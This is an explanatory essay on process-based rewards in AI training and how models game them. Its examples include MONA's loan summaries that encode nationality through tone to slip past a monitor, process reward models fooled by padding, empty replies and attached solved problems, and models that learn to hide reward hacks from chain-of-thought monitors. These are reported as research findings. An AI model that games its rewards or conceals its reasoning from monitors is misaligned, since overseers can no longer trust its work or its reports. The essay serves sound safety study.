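Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward, the sum contains all later rewards (which developers often discount), and $a_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. A good later result cannot make up for a step the overseer disapproved of, just as a passed sterility test cannot make up for a failed record.

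MONA targets reward hacks that need at least two steps working together. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested it in three artificial settings. They used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training, but only ordinary training also credited early steps with later rewards.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers withheld. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

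In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a very small surplus of income over expenses as a good sign for a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, but called it "extremely low" for an English applicant with identical finances.

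A simplified calculation shows why MONA removes the incentive for this. Suppose a correct decision earns a reward of 1, and neither an honest summary nor a coded one triggers the monitor. Ordinary training gives the honest summary an average reward of 0.7 and the coded one 1.0, so it reinforces the code. MONA gives both summaries zero because neither is penalized, so it does not favor the code. In the experiment, the MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its results.

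The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and scored twice, but the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's estimates noisy, the MONA agent completed the task less reliably. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance, and it still did not obstruct the camera.

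### How much foresight costs

MONA works only if the overseer's approval is independent of results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of a model complete the task after each summary and used the outcome as the approval, and the coded summaries came back. Rollout labels are therefore unsuitable for MONA. Papers present them as step-level supervision, but they score a step by what happens after it. Delegating approval to a better predictor can fail in the same way. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, traders in a prediction market notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the hack.

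MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful an action is. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough for someone to judge accurately.

MONA's drawback is that the model learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee, so it would probably never learn AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025. Whether less reward means worse work depends on how well the reward measures the work. In the programming task, the model that earned less reward did the job better because the reward was flawed.

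### Training on graded proofs

Mathematical proofs also lack a final answer to check against a key, but their quality doesn't depend on later events. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, using another model's rating of how rigorous the proofs were as the reward.

A team at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The reward for a predicted score $s'$ was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ was the expert score.

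The verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a proof the zero it deserves, even if the fault it cites doesn't exist. To address this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to do the same. Multiplying the meta-verifier's grade into the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. Because the verifier was trained to raise those grades, the gain may be smaller than it appears.

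The generator, which writes the proofs, also had to assess its own work. Otherwise it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the verifier's score for the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment. If the written self-assessment otherwise earns full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
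|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reporting a flaw in its own proof increases a generator's reward only if the verifier also detects the flaw. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof full marks, the generator receives a reward of 0.76 for correctly scoring the proof at zero and 1 for giving it full marks.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The team had the verifier analyze each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough analyses that gave that score, and full marks if it confirmed none of the reported faults. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic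 labels agreed well with expert judgment.

The best evidence for the method comes from experts who graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. To get these results, it wrote and revised many proofs of each problem until one passed 64 separate analyses or it had completed 16 rounds. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, the flaw survives all 64 about once in 850 cases, but a flaw that the model never recognizes survives every time. Small models would be risky verifiers because their main weakness in checking proofs is missing errors, and every missed error rewards the generator for a flawed proof.

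### What could replace the validation study?

Parametric release is safe because a validation study first tied the process readings to sterility. The European Commission requires readings that replace a final test to be "accurate predictors" of the finished product's quality. For proofs, a developer can meet a similar requirement by having experts grade a sample. For forecasts and policy advice, nobody can yet compare reasoning that was judged good with the outcomes it is supposed to produce. Even the MONA experiments relied on outcomes, because the researchers used better tests to find that the easy tests led to worse code.

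A developer could instead validate the judge on similar tasks with quick outcomes. For example, it could collect forecasts about the next six months, have the judge score the reasoning, and later check whether the better-scored forecasts were more accurate. The results would provide little evidence about the judge's scores on 30-year forecasts unless the same habits of reasoning work over both periods. The FDA expects manufacturers to validate sterilization under conditions that fully represent production, and this study would not meet that standard.

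A developer can also test the judge by inserting known flaws into sound arguments and counting how many it finds, much as a drug maker tests a sterilizer by placing spores in it. If the judge finds all 300 planted flaws, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of flaws of that kind. But nobody has ranked reasoning errors by how hard they are to find, the way drug makers can measure which organisms are hardest to kill, so the planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones a model makes.

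Developers also have no known equivalent of the formula for killing spores, which lets a drug maker measure a death rate and extrapolate to one survivor in a million vials. To show that a judge misses only one flaw in a million, a developer would have to plant about three million flaws, and the judge would have to find them all.

A validation study covers only the process it tested. The European rules require manufacturers to assess the risk of any change that could affect the product and then confirm that the change did no harm. Training changes a model's weights continually, and reward hacking can make the judge less accurate than it was in the study.

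## How do models earn high step scores without reasoning better?

In experiments published since 2025, models trained with process reward models have earned high scores by padding their solutions with trivial steps, putting a whole solution into a single step, attaching problems they could already solve, and replying with only "Thank you". Which trick a model learns depends largely on how the developer turns step scores into a reward.

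### Why the score and the reasoning drift apart

A process reward model learns from labelled solutions that some earlier model wrote, and its score for a new solution is the solution's real quality plus an error. Suppose that quality and error vary independently between attempts and follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. If a developer keeps the attempts with the highest scores, the average share of the extra score that comes from error is

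$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

If the standard deviation of the scorer's errors is half that of quality, error accounts for 20% of the gain in score from selection. On problems that the model almost never solves, quality hardly differs between attempts, so nearly all of the gain is error. Training repeats the selection many times, and each round can take the model further from the solutions the scorer learned from.

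Scorers are also less accurate on harder problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that one scorer's ratings matched the correctness of final answers reasonably well on MATH problems, but on a harder collection many solutions with right answers received low scores. Rollout labels add to the errors by rewarding mistakes that the model later corrects, according to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

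*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested how two families of open process reward models, Skywork and Qwen, respond to changes in a solution or its question. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered Skywork's scores by about 0.8 but hardly changed Qwen's. When the researchers inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen penalized some solutions heavily but still gave many others high scores.

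They then trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, using only step scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attribute 43% of the rise to style. AIME is very hard for a model with 1.5 billion weights, so the low accuracy doesn't prove that training damaged the model. But the experiment shows that scores can become nearly perfect without the model solving more problems.

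### Eleven steps scored four ways

Suppose a scorer gives 0.95 to each sound step, 0.10 to each wrong step, 0.99 to filler such as "we now simplify the expression", and 0.97 to a one-line reply that contains no mathematics.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sound steps and a right answer | 9.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Ten sound steps and one wrong one | 9.60 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
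| The same eleven steps and ten of filler | 19.50 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A one-line reply with no content | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

None of the four rules for combining step scores ranks the correct solution first. With the sum, adding a wrong step to a sound solution raises its score, and adding filler doubles it. Emadi showed that the sum can also favor a model with more correct steps over one with more flawless solutions. With the mean, a wrong step lowers the score, but adding filler restores most of the loss. The minimum and the product also lower the score for a wrong step, but they give their highest score to an empty reply.

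Tests on real scorers match part of this table. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) found that padding a solution raises its mean step score whenever the added steps score above the solution's average, and that using the minimum step score instead prevents this.

### Longer, shorter and empty solutions

Reinforcement learning usually adds up future rewards, so summing the step scores was the natural first choice. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models this way with a scorer that gave sound steps positive scores and wrong steps negative ones. In one published example, three steps of planning earned a total of 2.71, and the six steps of the actual solution, several of them wrong, earned −0.17. Stopping after the planning would have earned a higher score than continuing, and the models learned to stop there. Training collapsed after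 25 iterations. By iteration 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

Rahman and colleagues tried four reward formulas with a process reward model that writes out its checks, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One formula combined the verdict $y$, which is 0 or 1, with the share of steps marked correct:

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

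A failed solution with one wrong step earns 0.379 if it has 19 steps and 0.390 if it has 39. Training can magnify this small difference because it compares each attempt's score with those of 15 others at the same problem and divides by the standard deviation. This happens when all 16 attempts receive the same verdict, so their scores differ only in $k/n$, the fraction of correct steps. The models learned to break simple operations into many steps. For one problem about number bases, a model wrote 19 steps after 80 training iterations and 39 after 270, with separate steps for restating the notation. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four.

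Another formula rewarded the verdict but ignored any step whose mark disagreed with the verdict. Solutions grew longer with this formula too, because the process reward model performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong.

A third formula had the opposite effect. It gave each step in a $K$-step solution a reward of $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, then subtracted the average step reward $\mu$ at every step. Before rescaling, a fully correct solution therefore earns

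$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac1K-\mu\right) = 1-K\mu.$$

If $\mu$ is 0.1, a ten-step solution earns 0 and a one-step solution earns 0.9, so the models put their whole solution into one step. These failures occurred in versions with no penalty on the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse into one step when they subtracted an average once per step, and avoided it by spreading the subtraction over tokens.

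One study found models that wrote no reasoning at all, only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Its scorer reads from left to right and judges each step without knowing whether anything will follow. "Thank you" contains no error, so it scored well.

### A solved problem attached to an unsolved one

The simplest of Rahman's formulas used only the final verdict. In one example, a model was asked how many minutes a walk would take. It calculated only the walker's speed, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½. The process reward model judged the response as a whole and gave it the full reward of 1.

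Within 50 to 100 iterations, models trained this way earned perfect rewards, but their accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. A format rule fixed this by requiring exactly one answer, in one box, with no text after it. A short program can enforce the rule. With it, the same reward produced the improvement over answer-key training that Rahman and colleagues reported.

### When do step rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

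A format rule removes one trick at a time. A more general approach is to ask which step rewards cannot change the best policy at all. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition. Let $Q_S(h,a)$ be the highest expected total of step rewards that a model can still earn if it takes action $a$ in situation $h$, and let $Q_{\text{out}}(h,a)$ be the same for the outcome reward. Every policy that is best by step rewards is also best by outcome if and only if

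$$\arg\max_a Q_S(h,a) \subseteq \arg\max_a Q_{\text{out}}(h,a)$$

in every situation. The two rankings need not match below first place. If the outcome ranks three actions A, B, C, a step reward that ranks them A, C, B does no harm, but one that ties A with B can lead a model to choose B.

The condition applies to the total from an action onward, not to a single step's score. It holds whenever every error in these totals is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. If the best action leads to success 70% of the time and the next best 60%, errors below five percentage points are harmless. This is hard to meet in long solutions, because an error of one point per step can add up to 100 points over 100 steps.

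To test the condition, Wu and colleagues trained small models to choose which tools to consult before guessing a hidden answer, in a setting where the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. When the reward credited each action only with its immediate gain in information, the models became short-sighted. As the researchers gave actions more credit for later gains, the models moved toward the best choices. On the test situations, violations of the condition disappeared when each later gain kept between 90% and 95% of its value per step of delay. The step rewards came from a fixed formula, so the experiment tests the effect of short-sighted rewards but not of a learned scorer's mistakes.

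### Potential-based shaping

One construction always satisfies the condition. It comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that rates how promising each situation looks. The model then earns the change in $\Phi$ at every step, in addition to the outcome reward $R$. If $\Phi$ is zero once the attempt is over, the changes cancel:

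$$R + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = R - \Phi(s_1).$$

The model cannot influence $\Phi(s_1)$, because it depends only on the problem. (With discounted rewards, the potential needs the same discount.)

Suppose every attempt at a problem starts with a potential of 0.2. In an honest solution, the potential rises to 0.6 and then to 0.9, which earns the model 0.4 and 0.3. The model then loses 0.9 at the end and earns 1 for the right answer, for a total of 0.8. In a deceptive solution, misleading steps raise the potential to 0.9 at once. The model earns 0.7, loses 0.9 at the end and gets nothing for its wrong answer, for a total of −0.2. The two totals differ by 1, which is the difference in reward for the final answer. Padding doesn't increase the total either, because any rise in the potential is subtracted at the end.

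*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using the share of valid steps so far as the potential, and presents process reward models in general as an application of this theorem. The general claim is too broad, because the formulas that failed above used the scores themselves as rewards, rather than changes in the scores, and never deducted any reward. The advantages that Jia and colleagues recommend as step rewards fit the theorem much better, since they are changes in the chance of success.

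Without an outcome reward, shaping gives every attempt at a problem the same total, $-\Phi(s_1)$, so it is useless where nobody can check the answer. Even with an outcome reward, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps earns as much as a sound one. Shaping can help a model learn faster, but it cannot make valid reasoning a goal in its own right. The theorem's guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, which a model may never reach with limited training.

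### Scoring by the weakest step

To reduce hacking, Cheng and colleagues rewarded each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Hacking still appeared in every run that used only step scores, but at about iteration 270 instead of 25. Before then, the best model averaged 49.3% on the five tests, compared with 48.3% for one trained on the answer key. They reported the best version saved during training, so the 49.3% doesn't reflect the later collapse.

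Supplying the right answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%, though nearly all of the extra gain came from one of the five exams. Training with the sum still collapsed just as early, even with those answers supplied.

Tiwari's results also show that scoring a solution by its lowest step gives only limited protection. The researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. For the smaller Skywork model, which they scored by the last step, the search raised the average from 0.24 to 0.95, typically with formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". For the Qwen model, scored by its lowest step, the same search lowered the average from 0.66 to 0.44. But the model they trained against Qwen's scores exploited them by writing very little and so avoiding mistakes. When trained against Skywork's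 scores, the model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. According to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, the minimum also fails if a model rewrites the lowest-scoring step to look better, or if the scorer is confidently wrong.

### Letting the answer check decide first

VeriGate uses step scores only when the answer check cannot distinguish between the model's attempts at a problem. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. If some succeed and others fail, the answer check alone determines the reward. If all eight fail, the model would normally learn nothing, so VeriGate compares the attempts by their step scores. Better step scores therefore cannot earn a wrong answer a higher reward than a right answer to the same problem.

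Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule with a 1.5-billion-weight model. These are its average accuracies on six mathematics tests:

| Reward | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's comparison of step scores | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Training on the answer check alone gave 24.8%. The rule made far more difference than the method of combining scores, and most of the remaining gain over the answer check came from one competition. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6%, compared with 42.0% for the answer check.

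Step scores still have a lot of influence under VeriGate. They matter most on problems where every attempt fails, which is also where they are least accurate. Before training, the small model failed every attempt at 46% of the MATH problems and 83% of the harder collection. For each step, VeriGate adds up the scores from that step to the end, then compares these sums across all eight attempts. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick has no effect on training if it raises all the sums for a problem by the same amount. The proof does not cover a trick that only some attempts use, or one that raises every step's score equally, because that adds more to the sums for early steps than to those for late ones. An attempt with more steps could also build up larger sums and gain an advantage.

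### Retraining the scorer

Developers can also train the scorer on the tricks that earned undeserved high scores. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* reports that such repairs also worked on problems outside the repair data. However, the paper's attacks show a range of tricks that work without establishing the worst possible one, so the repairs don't guarantee protection against new tricks. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the scorer repeatedly as the model changes. DeepSeek did this by training its proof verifier on the generator's new proofs. Repeated retraining is closer to process control than a single repair before deployment.

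### Milestones for agents

An agent's actions can change something outside its text, so developers can also reward those changes. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained agents to operate a phone through its screen. A language model read a successful run and listed its milestones, such as having clicked the search button. In later runs, the agent earned credit for reaching them in order. Each milestone counted only once, so repeating an action earned no extra credit. Failed runs earned partial credit for the milestones they reached, and the milestone reward shrank during training so that task success counted for more and more.

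| Reward in training | Tasks completed, 3-billion-weight agent | Tasks completed, 7-billion-weight agent |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Success or failure only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Scores for each action | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Milestones | 31.0% | 44.0% |

The larger agent completed five more of the test's 116 tasks when trained with milestones than when trained on success alone. Of the 21 hardest tasks, it completed four after training with milestones, two after training on success alone and three with no further training.

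These milestones are only partly objective. The system compares a description of the agent's action with the milestone's text and accepts a close enough match. It doesn't check the phone's state, though such a check would be harder to fool. The method also needs at least one successful run of a task before it has any milestones to reward.

### Outcome rewards are gamed too

Without the format rule, both process reward models in Rahman's experiments failed within 100 iterations, while an outcome reward model lasted about 400 before the same trick of attaching solved problems worked on it. This is one comparison in one domain, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists outcome reward models as easier to hack than process reward models. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding the answer that most of 16 attempts agreed on. After 150 iterations, the models had learned to give the same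 wrong answer every time.

Even when one of Cheng's runs combined step scores with an answer key, some long and highly repetitive responses ended in the right answer and earned full marks. Training collapsed within five iterations of their first appearance. Giving such responses no reward did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the researchers' detector missed.

What differs is how easily a developer can find the error. Researchers recognized most of these step-score hacks because the scores rose while the share of right answers stayed flat or fell. Where answers are uncheckable, that alarm is missing. A second scorer can partly replace it. Agrawal and colleagues had a different process reward model rate the responses of two trained models, both of which got fewer than 2% of the answers right:

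| Trained with | Score from the scorer used in training | Score from the other scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The sharp drop in the first row shows the hacking. The second row is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because the other scorer, Math-Shepherd, is poor at finding errors and two scorers can miss the same errors. Neither scorer would detect a model that had learned to leave its shortcuts out of the written reasoning.

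The fix depends on the kind of error. Whether the reward comes from steps or from answers, a developer can use a format rule to stop a model from attaching extra problems and a length limit to discourage padding. If the scorer mistakes confident style for valid logic, the developer needs new labels from someone who can tell the difference. An answer key can reliably check the result of a mathematics problem with a known answer, but the developer needs an expert to read a flawed proof or a bad forecast.

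## Does written reasoning show the real process, and does it still do so after training on it?

A step checker sees only what a model writes. If the chain of thought leaves out whatever decided the answer, the checker can grade every line correctly and still miss the fault. The chain of thought therefore serves as a measurement of the model's reasoning as well as a piece of work. An engineer would want to know whether that measurement was accurate to begin with, and whether it stayed accurate once a reward depended on it.

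### Correct steps and faithful steps

A reasoning step can be correct without being faithful to the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a prompt asks whether 391 is prime and accidentally includes the answer key, which says "no". The model writes that 391 = 17 × 23, so 391 is not prime. Both statements are true, so a step checker would give them full marks whether the model found the factors unaided or started from the key and looked for a justification.

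Faithfulness matters when someone uses the reasoning to infer something about the model, such as whether it would get the next problem right without the key, or whether an applicant's nationality affected its decision on a loan. It hardly matters when anyone can check the work directly, as with 17 times 23 or a proof that Lean accepts.

Many safety researchers care more about monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes this as how well an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still give an overseer enough information to identify them.

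### Tests with planted hints

Nobody can read a model's computation directly and compare it with the written reasoning, so researchers add a known influence on the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

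In 2025, an Anthropic team tested how often a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights and 498 questions. Models switched to the answer suggested by a text hint in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

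Young also scored the same cases by applying keyword rules, then having a panel of three other models judge any the rules didn't settle.

| The hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to the judging model | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
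| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the second row probably arises because the two scorers define acknowledgment differently. The keyword rules counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judging model had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint, claim to set it aside and then follow it. A measurement that changes from 54% to 97% depending on the scorer can't support a precise claim about any model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possibly an updated model.

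In a cruder count based on keywords alone, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer that a user sees about 28.6% of the time. For one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Even imperfect reasoning is therefore useful, because an overseer who reads only final answers would learn very little about the hints.

### Is an omission the same as a false account?

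Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A network's computation runs through many components at once, so any short text about it has to leave things out. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer. Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to these failures.

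In one of these tests, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text for something. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of the cases that the hint test had classified as unfaithful, and in one setting it changed in 60%. In another test, researchers make the model unlearn a single reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the chains that they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

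They also had the models answer each hinted question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting. Zaman and Srivastava take the first result as a sign that the written reasoning was incomplete, since the model could report the hint but often didn't.

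That distinction matters for understanding models, but it doesn't help an overseer much. A model that mentions a hint in 13% of its attempts will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, since $1-0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, but the overseer has to judge the one attempt that the model acted on.

Their warning does apply to how developers might respond. Training models to mention hints would raise their scores on hint tests without necessarily making the rest of their reasoning more faithful.

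### Tasks too hard to do without writing

A better reply to the hint tests is that their hints are too easy to use. A model can take in "the professor says A" while computing a single piece of text, so it doesn't need to write about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested models with hints that were harder to use.

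METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers were integers, so that guessing was impractical. It kept problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, so if the model then solved one with a clue, it must have used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to an email exchange in which the reader had to solve a brainteaser and add four to the result. METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything.

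METR judged the reasoning by two standards. Strict faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue. Relaxed faithfulness requires the model either to acknowledge this or to show every major step of working the clue out. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The reasoning fails the strict standard because the model made up the dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the whole calculation.

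Models often failed the strict standard even with complex clues. By the relaxed standard, METR found only three possible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. If the runs were independent, the failure rate would be at most about one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. But the runs shared 131 clues and a handful of models, so they were not independent and the evidence is weaker than that. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all, which may have made them reveal more in their reasoning.

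It then tested whether another model, given the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, could detect that a clue had been used. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It did almost as well with easy clues, where the reasoning was often unfaithful by the strict standard. Even a check this accurate would raise mostly false alarms if the behavior were rare. If one run in a hundred involved the behavior, about four out of five alarms would be false, but only about one in 14,000 of the runs that passed would contain it.

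*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests individual steps, which is closer to what a step checker judges. It removes one step at a time and counts that step as necessary if the answer changes. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on the sixth, a set of medical questions. A low figure doesn't prove that the written steps play no part in producing the answer, because a step that double-checks earlier work would also count as unnecessary. Some of the tasks, such as telling whether a film review is positive, also barely require written reasoning.

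METR's reassurance holds only while the behavior is too complex for a model to carry out without writing out its reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what models can do without a chain of thought. It expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

### Inspectors under pressure

The errors discussed so far were in readings that nobody had a reason to distort, such as the laboratory tests that missed Salmonella because of sanitizer. Pressure can also lead people to distort readings, which has often happened in factories.

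Quality engineers call the mildest form flinching. Suppose a shaft may be at most 25.00 millimeters across and the inspector's gauge shows 25.01. The inspector knows that rejecting the part means an argument with the production manager and that a hundredth of a millimeter probably won't matter, so he or she records 25.00. Over a few thousand parts, the recorded readings pile up at the limit, with almost none just above it. The inspector may still report every clearly bad part honestly.

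Deming described a stronger case in *Out of the Crisis*. A plant's final audit recorded an average of 8.8% defective items over two months, and the daily figure never reached 10%. According to rumor, the manager would close the plant if it did. Deming concluded that the inspector was afraid and that the figures were worthless.

Real samples would vary more than the figures on this chart. If the inspector examined 200 items a day (an assumed number) and the true defect rate was 8.8%, chance alone would push the daily figure to 10% or higher on about three days in ten. The probability of staying below 10% for 40 working days is less than one in a million. The chart shows that something is wrong with the record, but we can't recover the true defect rate from it.

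In October 2017 the Japanese manufacturer Kobe Steel admitted that employees had altered inspection data for aluminum and copper products to make them appear to meet customers' specifications. More than 500 customers had received some of these products. The company's own investigation traced the practice back to the 1970s and blamed, among other things, an emphasis on profit and a habit of accepting orders that its processes could not reliably fill. Customers had specifications, certificates and test results for every shipment, but the altered results did not show what inspectors had actually measured.

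Deming's remedy, the eighth of his 14 points, was to drive out fear. In practice, nobody should suffer for reporting a bad number. A model in training has no fear and need not intend to mislead anyone. But training makes a way of writing rarer if it earns less reward than another, and that is enough to produce the same kind of record as fear does.

### Penalizing bad intentions

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could sometimes make the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote plainly in its reasoning that it was going to do this. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, caught 95% of these hacks when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

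The team then trained the model with a penalty whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. After a little of this training, the model solved more problems properly. With more of it, the model still hacked at a substantial rate, but the monitor detected almost none of the hacking.

A simplified calculation shows how the same penalty can help at first and do harm later. Suppose a model hacks in half its attempts and mentions the hack 90% of the time. Hacks always pass the tests, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. An attempt earns a reward if it passes and the monitor finds nothing. Each round of training then reweights each kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward.

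| Rounds of training | Honest attempts | Hacks that the reasoning mentions | Hacks that it does not mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| 3 | 21% | 0% | 79% |

After one round, the penalty has halved the hacking. By the third, most attempts are hacks, yet the monitor has reported none since the first round. As with any training that rewards work for being accepted, honest work may still improve fast enough to outcompete hacking. But the developer can't tell from a falling alarm rate whether hacking has become less common, as in round one, or more common, as in round three.

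The coded loan summaries in the experiment of Farquhar and colleagues were a small case of the same pattern.

### Google's accidental exposure

In October 2026 Google published a measurement from a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not designed as an experiment on this subject and was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

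| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Wording related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Reasoning can change during training for many reasons, so the fall alone could have been a coincidence. Google considers the comparison evidence that the direct pressure caused the fall.

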